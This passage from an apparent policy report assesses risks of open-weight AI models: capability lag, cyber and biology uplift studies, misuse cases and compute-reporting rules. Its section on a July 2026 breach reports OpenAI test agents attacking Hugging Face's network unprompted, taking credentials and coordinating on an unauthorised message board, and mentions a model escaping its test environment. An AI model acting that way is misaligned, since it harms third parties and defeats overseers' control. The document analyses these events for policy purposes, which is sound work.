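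The lag also varies by field. Both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were closer to the frontier in UK AISI's short cyber tasks than in CAISI's overall comparison, so defenders who relied on the general lag of eight months would have overestimated how far behind the models were on those tasks. Kimi K3 was further behind in cyber than overall. Rogin and Frankel reported that it came within three points of the top closed model on a general index, but it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks against flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

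These differences make it hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's cyber figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four. Epoch AI's cyber estimate for October is close to the top of UK AISI's July range, but it covers a different model and uses different tests, so it does not show that the gap widened over the summer. All the estimates also leave out closed models that outsiders cannot test, so the lag behind the best model in existence would be longer.

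For an attacker, the published figures may overstate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the most they could do, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks. A user whose closed model refuses such work may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that scores lower. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this happened to a defender, Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards stopped American models from helping.

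A low price can also make an older capability more useful. UK AISI estimated that tasks which both V4 Pro and a comparable closed model solved every time cost $0.28 each with V4 Pro and $12.50 with the closed model. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may vary. Even so, someone who can make more than forty attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with the closed model may not need the newest model.

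The lag is longer, however, for people who want to avoid renting a large machine. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few people own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. If open-weight models lag by four months, near the bottom of the range of estimates, one would match Mythos Preview around 7 August 2026. A lag of nine months, a little longer than CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, would move that date to around 7 January 2027.

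This calculation assumes that past lags predict the next one. UK AISI warned against that assumption because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since testing began in 2023. Before those jumps, open-weight models had kept pace with closed ones up to February 2026.

Two strong open-weight models arrived within or near the window. Kimi K3, from July, did not match the best closed models. In the joint evaluation, it failed to achieve arbitrary code execution (the ability to run any command on the target) against any of the 41 browser flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. It did complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi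 K3 was more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long tasks but had no verified success on the hardest set of problems.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Axios described it as nearly as good at hacking as American AI. Counting back Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months from that announcement would make GLM-5.3 comparable to closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from the finding's publication on 16 October would make it comparable to closed models of mid-March to mid-April, when Mythos Preview was announced. Neither calculation is a direct comparison of the two models.

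A more worrying Epoch AI finding, from 29 October, is that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Because one result counts releases and the other counts patches, they can't be used to rank the models. They do suggest that within about seven months an open-weight model gained one of the valuable capabilities that made Mythos Preview alarming. None of these results shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview across a broad set of cyber tasks.

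### What shortens the lag, and what may lengthen it

Followers have an easier job than leaders because they know that a result is possible and can study the papers and weights that other developers publish. Reaching a given level of capability also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek used about a fifth as many for its V3.2 model of December 2025, which scored 146 on the index against GPT-4's 126. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it with perhaps a tenth of the computation, though Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

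Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can save more work. A developer sends a closed model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives it worked examples of skills that the closed model's developer built up through long experiments. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. The accusation matters for policy because it implies that American companies are unwillingly helping to close the gap. But proof that a developer had collected Claude's answers would not show how much of its model's ability came from them, since the developer also has its own data and engineers.

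The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploits than at general work. This is plausible because a distilled model learns from its teacher only through the answers it sees, and closed services try to block answers about attacks. The model might therefore pick up its teacher's coding and reasoning but little of its hacking skill. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot AI had put less effort into cyber training, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

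If distillation matters a great deal, closed developers can somewhat lengthen the lag. They can look for accounts that send prompts in bulk, hide a model's intermediate reasoning, and limit who gets access. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing, which gave outsiders fewer chances to collect the model's answers. Copyists can respond by spreading requests over many accounts or by distilling from a weaker model that is generally available.

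Scarce chips should slow Chinese developers too, and a US rule of November 2026 deals with chips they use remotely. The effect on the lag is hard to isolate. DeepSeek's figures suggest that developers can partly make up for having fewer chips by getting more from each operation, but a company with both good methods and plentiful chips can still try more ideas and train larger models.

### What defenders can do with the time

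UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. They can use these models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Mozilla did this with Firefox after getting access to Mythos Preview. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

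Mozilla can send an update to most of its users, but many organisations can't. A hospital may depend on old equipment that it can't easily update or take out of service. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, objects that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. He is probably right about defenders who have the staff to build and run such systems. For others, a patch they have not installed may make matters worse, since GLM-5.3 could work out attacks from patches.

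The useful part of the lag between closed and open-weight models is the time left after defenders have got access to the closed model, found the flaws and installed the fixes. Four months may be ample for fixing a browser but far too short for a hospital network. The lag also gives the public no protection if attackers get round the closed model's safeguards during it, or if the model's first users are mostly large companies.

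### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

Most of the models in these estimates are Chinese, so the lag depends heavily on a few companies' decisions to publish. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety testing and offered early access to selected partners. The reporters Baptista and Chen quote an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. But two weeks adds little to a lag of several months, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

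A complete stop would have a larger effect. If OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, had been the best open-weight model left at the end of May 2026, the lag would have been about 16 months instead of four to six. This rough estimate compares gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index with an uncertainty of several points, with o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025 that scored slightly higher. Most of the lag would come from the lack of a successor, because gpt-oss-120b was only about six months behind o3-mini when OpenAI released it. Another American or European developer could shorten the gap again with one strong release, and the national open-weight initiative that two House committees recommended in November would encourage such a release.

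If Chinese companies stopped publishing model weights, existing copies would stay in use. The change would not slow the Chinese state, which could still ask the companies for their unpublished models. Criminals would not get newer Chinese models, but neither would defenders like those at Hugging Face, who turned to GLM-5.2 when they could not get help from American models.

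## What open weights add for cyber attackers and weapons-makers

The third premise is that open-weight models give attackers and weapons-makers real additional help. The evidence is stronger for hacking than for weapons. Researchers can have a model attack a test network and count how often it takes control, and investigators can study real intrusions. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, so researchers use harmless substitutes and have to judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

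### How the comparison changes the answer

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure marginal risk against much the same alternatives as NTIA does, closed models and existing technology. They propose that anyone who assesses it should work through six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
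2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps with open models of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete, including those on cybersecurity and biological weapons. An incomplete study may still reach the right conclusion, but it does not by itself show that open models have increased the risk.

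Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They rated the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low, because attackers had used automated tools for this for years, defenders could use such tools to find and fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They rated the added risk from non-consensual sexual images of real people as considerable, because open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused documented harm.

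The low rating for cyber rested on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both looked reasonable in early 2024, but events in 2026 have made them less certain.

How much an open-weight model adds for an attacker depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, hypothetically, that a criminal of moderate skill wants to take over a small company's network and would have a 22 per cent chance of success using a new open-weight model.

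| What he would otherwise use | Chance of success with it | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools and web search | 5 per cent | 17 points |
| Last year's best open-weight model | 12 per cent | 10 points |
| A closed model whose safeguards sometimes stop him | 20 per cent | 2 points |
| The same closed model with its safeguards off | 30 per cent | Minus 8 points |

A supporter of restriction could truthfully say that the new model more than quadruples a criminal's chances, and its developer that a more dangerous model is already on the market. The decision to publish the weights should depend on how the model compares with the best alternative the criminal could get if they stayed private. If he can open an account with the closed service, publication adds 2 points to his chances. If he can't, or is afraid of leaving records, it adds 10. The last row, for a closed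 model with its safeguards off, matters least because an ordinary criminal can't buy one.

Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success does. An open-weight model could increase the number of attempts without making each one more likely to succeed, because nobody can close the attacker's account and trying again may take few resources.

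Real estimates are much harder to make than this example suggests. NTIA thought quantifying marginal risk would be extremely difficult even with perfect predictions of future models' performance. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to publish a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and can't account for unforeseen harms.

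### A simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI has measured much of the cyber capability at issue with a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

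A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That network includes industrial control equipment, and no model had completed it before.

The results show that these models can sometimes carry out the whole attack, but ten attempts per model are too few to rank them reliably. Three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six successes with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent.

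The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models started with access to the network instead of having to break in. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security software, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may also understate the danger, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might do better.

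A skilled intruder could already carry out such an attack in about 20 hours. A model that does it alone would save time and might let the intruder attack many targets at once. It could help someone without the skill even more, but UK AISI tested models working by themselves and did not measure how much an unskilled person would gain.

All the models that UK AISI named in these two reports are closed. In July, the joint UK and US evaluation found that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated corporate attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 adds no ability that the best closed models lack, but it probably adds some to what people could previously run on private machines. One success is weak evidence of how much it adds.

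### Malware that queried an open-weight model

Attackers may not use a model in the ways that tests show are possible. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's national computer emergency team, describes an attack that did use a language model. Someone posing as a ministry representative emailed Ukrainian government bodies from a compromised account, with an attachment containing a program called LameHug.

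The LameHug malware used a language model to turn written task descriptions into computer commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, the model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba. The malware collected basic information about the infected machine, searched its folders for documents and sent them to the attackers. CERT-UA linked the operation, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, calls LameHug the first known malware to query language models during an attack.

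This is good evidence that a state-backed group was willing to use an open-weight model, but weak evidence that the model helped it much. Spies can collect files with a fixed script, without AI. Security software might find newly generated commands harder to recognise than commands written in advance, but CERT-UA does not claim this in its notice.

LameHug sent its requests to Hugging Face's hosted service, so it also did not depend on the most distinctive feature of open weights, the ability to run a model privately. Another company could have detected the traffic and cut it off. A closed model could probably have done the same job, because a request for a command that lists files looks harmless on its own and an operator's filter might well let it through.

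### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more ambitious operation that used a closed model. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion work.

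That percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how many of the organisations the group broke into or could have broken into without Claude. The estimate also comes from the company that runs the model and holds the logs.

Claude's safeguards did not stop the group from starting, but Anthropic could see the activity and act on it. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have had no record of the activity. The group still chose an American service that might expose it, perhaps because Claude was better at the work or more convenient. If open-weight models become good enough for the same work, a group like this would have less reason to take that risk.

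Published cases of misuse tend to overrepresent closed models by an unknown amount, so it would be a mistake to compare the danger of closed and open-weight models by counting them. Operators of closed models can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find. In one public malware catalogue, the entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 codes of the kind the company uses to label hostile groups. No developer can compile such a report about people who run its open-weight model on their own computers. Their attacks become known only if a victim or investigator recovers evidence of the model, as happened with LameHug.

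### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how little a victim may learn about the model behind an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that autonomous AI agents entered through the company's data-processing system, took credentials and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Even with a log of more than 17,000 events, the company could not tell whether the agents ran on a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one.

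OpenAI (2026), the operator, then publicly acknowledged the incident on 21 July, and SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* identified GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable OpenAI model as the source. If the source had been an open-weight model run privately, only the person running it could have identified it.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and they searched for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical review came to a similar view and thought the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously.

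METR, a research institute that examined the agents' behaviour, found that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). It also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

The breach therefore falls under the danger that the 2023 executive order described as a model evading human control, rather than under misuse. It is still relevant to what attackers might do with such models, because it happened on the network of a working company, Hugging Face, which had monitoring systems and security staff that UK AISI's simulated network lacked. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, though Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

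Few criminals could reproduce this, because they would need models as capable as OpenAI's and enough computing power to run hundreds of agents. But an attacker working towards a chosen goal might do more damage than agents that were looking for test answers.

The incident also suggests that closed weights don't ensure control. OpenAI had the weights, the machines and the logs, yet Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI acknowledged it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that some of the most disturbing incidents have involved closed models. He adds that, according to cybersecurity researchers, Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. Both open and closed models can escape, but only the operator of a closed model can then shut down every copy.

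### What defenders gain

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the breach is one of the clearest examples of an open-weight model helping a defender. Closed models had blocked the company's requests, which contained real attack commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. By running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the company did in hours what would usually take days, without having to send attack data or stolen credentials elsewhere.

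GLM-5.2 would lose much of that advantage if closed-model providers gave verified investigators a version with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face told the providers about the problem and said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Even if providers offered such a version, open weights would still let a victim keep sensitive data on its own machines and act during an emergency without a provider's approval. A small organisation may be unable to use either advantage, because it needs suitable hardware and staff who can prepare the model before an attack.

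Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally that AI favours defenders because they have better access to the systems under attack. A company can see its own traffic, logs and code, and a model that examines these quickly can expose an intruder. UK AISI also notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. But Kapoor and colleagues recognise that better models don't remove defenders' old disadvantage of having to deal with every flaw when an attacker needs only one usable flaw.

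The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on when each side gets access. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, so they had a head start on fixing vulnerabilities. If a developer releases a new capability as open weights straight away, both sides get it on the same day. Once attackers can get the capability elsewhere, withholding the weights protects people less and may leave defenders like Hugging Face without a tool they need. Open release is therefore riskiest when a cyber capability is new, and easier to justify once it is widespread.

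For cyberattacks, the premise is plausible and partly supported. Frontier models can carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks, and open-weight models are gaining the same ability later. Publishing the weights mainly gives attackers access that no operator can monitor or cut off. LameHug does not show that attackers have gained much from that access so far, and the two larger operations involved closed models. Better evidence would come from comparing how similar attackers perform against an actively defended network when they use an open-weight model, a closed model with its normal safeguards, and older tools.

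### A laboratory trial with novices

A model can do the work of hacking itself because hacking takes place on computers, but making a biological weapon also takes physical work, and a model can only advise the person doing it. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that two early studies found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

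In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to a group that could use the internet without AI or one that could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

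They attempted tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 per cent) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The difference is far from statistically significant. On its face, this is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

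The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

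The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gives good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 had an enormous effect on beginners, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

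Participants also had trouble getting useful help. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a beginner may not recognise these mistakes. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video shows hand movements better than text does.

An expert might have got more from the same models by knowing what to ask and which answers to reject. The trial included no such experts, and participants' only training in using models was a four-hour introduction. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and software built around them may guide a user through the work. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never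 had to join the tasks into one continuous project. Those omissions made the work easier than a real weapons project, so the completion rates are weak evidence of how many beginners could carry one out.

The trial used closed models with their safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous exchanges, turned off. The result is therefore relevant to open-weight models of similar ability, whose users can remove the safeguards. But the trial compared access to a model with access to the internet alone, so it does not show whether publishing weights adds anything to what a closed service already offers.

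### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other models before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make the most dangerous version of the model that a well-funded attacker could produce. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

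The team first trained the model to comply with requests it should refuse, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it on biological questions and web searching to improve its biology skills. For cyber, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the tests were meant to establish whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. "High" is OpenAI's term for a level that calls for stronger precautions. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

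Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

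The results for cyber were clearer, since extra training barely helped and all versions of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model succeeded on any of the five simulated networks without hints. The models mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. That conclusion includes chemical weapons, although nearly all the weapons tests that Wallace and colleagues describe covered biology. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It decided that publishing the weights would add little, and released them.

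This is a much better test than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests as released, because it accounts for what people can do with the weights. It may overstate the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, and those models' worst versions might have been closer to gpt-oss than the scores suggest. It may also understate the risk, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

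Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made the decision under its own framework, without external oversight. An outside group, SecureBio, helped run tests, but OpenAI chose the standard and applied it to itself. Özcan and colleagues also call the approach a moving target. Wallace and colleagues likewise worry about small increases in risk that build up from release to release, and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

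The study also bears on filtering training data. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on about half as much material from several biology-related datasets as it otherwise would have. Yet gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the material evidently did little, but this doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who got better results by removing nearly all such material.

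### What has changed since 2025

The cyber findings in OpenAI's study were soon out of date. In August 2025 the altered gpt-oss could not complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated corporate attack set by UK and US government testers. The two results show that a reassuring finding about one open-weight model may not apply to the next, but they don't measure the rate of improvement because the networks differed.

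The finding on biology may have become outdated just as quickly. In July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. CAISI estimated that the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. If skill in biology has kept pace with general ability, people can now download a model at or above the level that OpenAI treated as High. This is uncertain, because CAISI's estimate doesn't directly measure capability relevant to biological weapons, and Kimi K3's relatively poor score at writing exploits shows that a model can be strong in general but weaker in a dangerous speciality.

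MacCarthy cites a demonstration by Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model how to make a dangerous virus and told it that he wanted to start a pandemic. Someone had removed the model's safeguards, and it answered. This confirms that the safeguards were gone, but not that the answer was correct, that a beginner could have followed it, or that it went beyond what he could have found in a library. A more useful test would give a 2026 open-weight model the kind of hostile training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, then measure how much it helps both beginners and trained biologists with harmless laboratory work.

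Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse should not count as evidence of safety. For very rare events, they are nearly right. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack were 1 per cent a year without open-weight models and 2 per cent with them. The probability of three years without an attack would be about 97 per cent in the first case and 94 per cent in the second, so such a period would provide almost no evidence of whether the models had doubled the risk. Cyber attacks are common enough for a large increase to show up sooner, although investigators would still struggle to trace it to open weights.

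It remains unproven that open weights add substantially to the risk of biological weapons. The laboratory trial found that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners no large benefit, and OpenAI's study found that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. Neither result rules out that a 2026 model could substantially help someone with scientific training, who would have fewer of the practical difficulties that defeated most participants in the trial but would still face the later practical steps that Guerra of RAND described. The biological-weapons argument for restricting open weights therefore depends mainly on how terrible a successful attack would be and on the fact that nobody can withdraw a model after publication. These may be good enough reasons for caution, but they don't show how much risk open weights add.

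## Why governments struggle to see who trains frontier models

Premise 4 is that governments cannot reliably see who trains advanced models, which they would need to do to act before a model is published. The United States dropped its one general reporting requirement in January 2025 and now depends mostly on what developers volunteer. Officials do know which few American companies train the largest models, but they know much less about Chinese developers who rent chips abroad or about models that a company uses but never releases.

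### Why officials count computing power

Training a model takes data, methods and computing power. Data and methods are easy to copy and hard to trace. The computing power comes from specialised chips that only a few companies can design and manufacture, and a large training run uses thousands of them for months. Officials can require a licence to export these chips and ask data-centre operators how many they have. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has intermittently tightened its controls on advanced computing and chipmaking since October 2022, mainly to limit what Chinese companies can obtain.

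Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N includes only the parameters used.

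DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty applies. Its main attraction is that a developer chooses the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) before the run starts, so it can tell a regulator in advance how large the run will be. Nobody can test a model's skill at hacking until the model exists. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, because two developers can use the same amount and end up with models of very different ability. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to such thresholds on behalf of the Center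 for Data Innovation, a think tank. A threshold is more useful as a rough way of deciding which developers to question than as a measure of danger.

### The federal reporting duty and its end

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first general duty to report. A company that was training a dual-use foundation model, or planned to, had to tell the federal government about its training plans, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) notes that the order also covered large computing clusters and some cloud services sold to foreigners. The order's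 legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

The main threshold was high, at roughly five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, so the order targeted models that companies had not yet built. The threshold for reporting a cluster was also high, at 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard chip for AI training at the time.

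The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the reporting duty routine in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that "covered U.S. persons" would have had to report every quarter and answer BIS's questions. A Chinese company training a model in China or Malaysia would not have had to do either.

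A separate proposal, from January 2024, would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers renting American computing power, which officials call a know-your-customer check. The companies would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that might help with cyberattacks.

Biden left office with both proposals unfinished, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so his administration could in principle still complete them. The duty to report foreigners' training runs depended on Biden's order. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's June 2026 order relies on voluntary oversight.

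Officials would have learned a good deal from the lost reports about the next generation of closed American models, but little about open-weight ones. Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the threshold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to DeepSeek-V3 and less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

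### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations but counts any fine-tuning by the developer toward the total. Developers above that figure must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and send the same office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models used inside the company.

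New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish similar safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois legislators also considered bills on frontier models in 2026.

Under these laws, officials learn more about risks and failures than about training. A state agency that receives an incident report learns that something went wrong with a model, but not what the developer plans to train next or where its chips are. A state can fine a company that does business there, but it has much less power over a company in Beijing that posts its weights online.

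| Measure | What it requires | Who receives the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Training plans, security and test results above 10²⁶ operations; large clusters | Federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule, 2024 | Quarterly reports on the same matters | BIS | Only ever a proposal; the order behind it is gone |
| Cloud customer rule, 2024 | Identity checks on foreign customers; reports of their large training runs | Cloud companies, and the Commerce Department for the reports | Unfinished when Biden left office; the order behind the training reports is gone |
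| California's act | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents, summaries of internal risk | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | In force |
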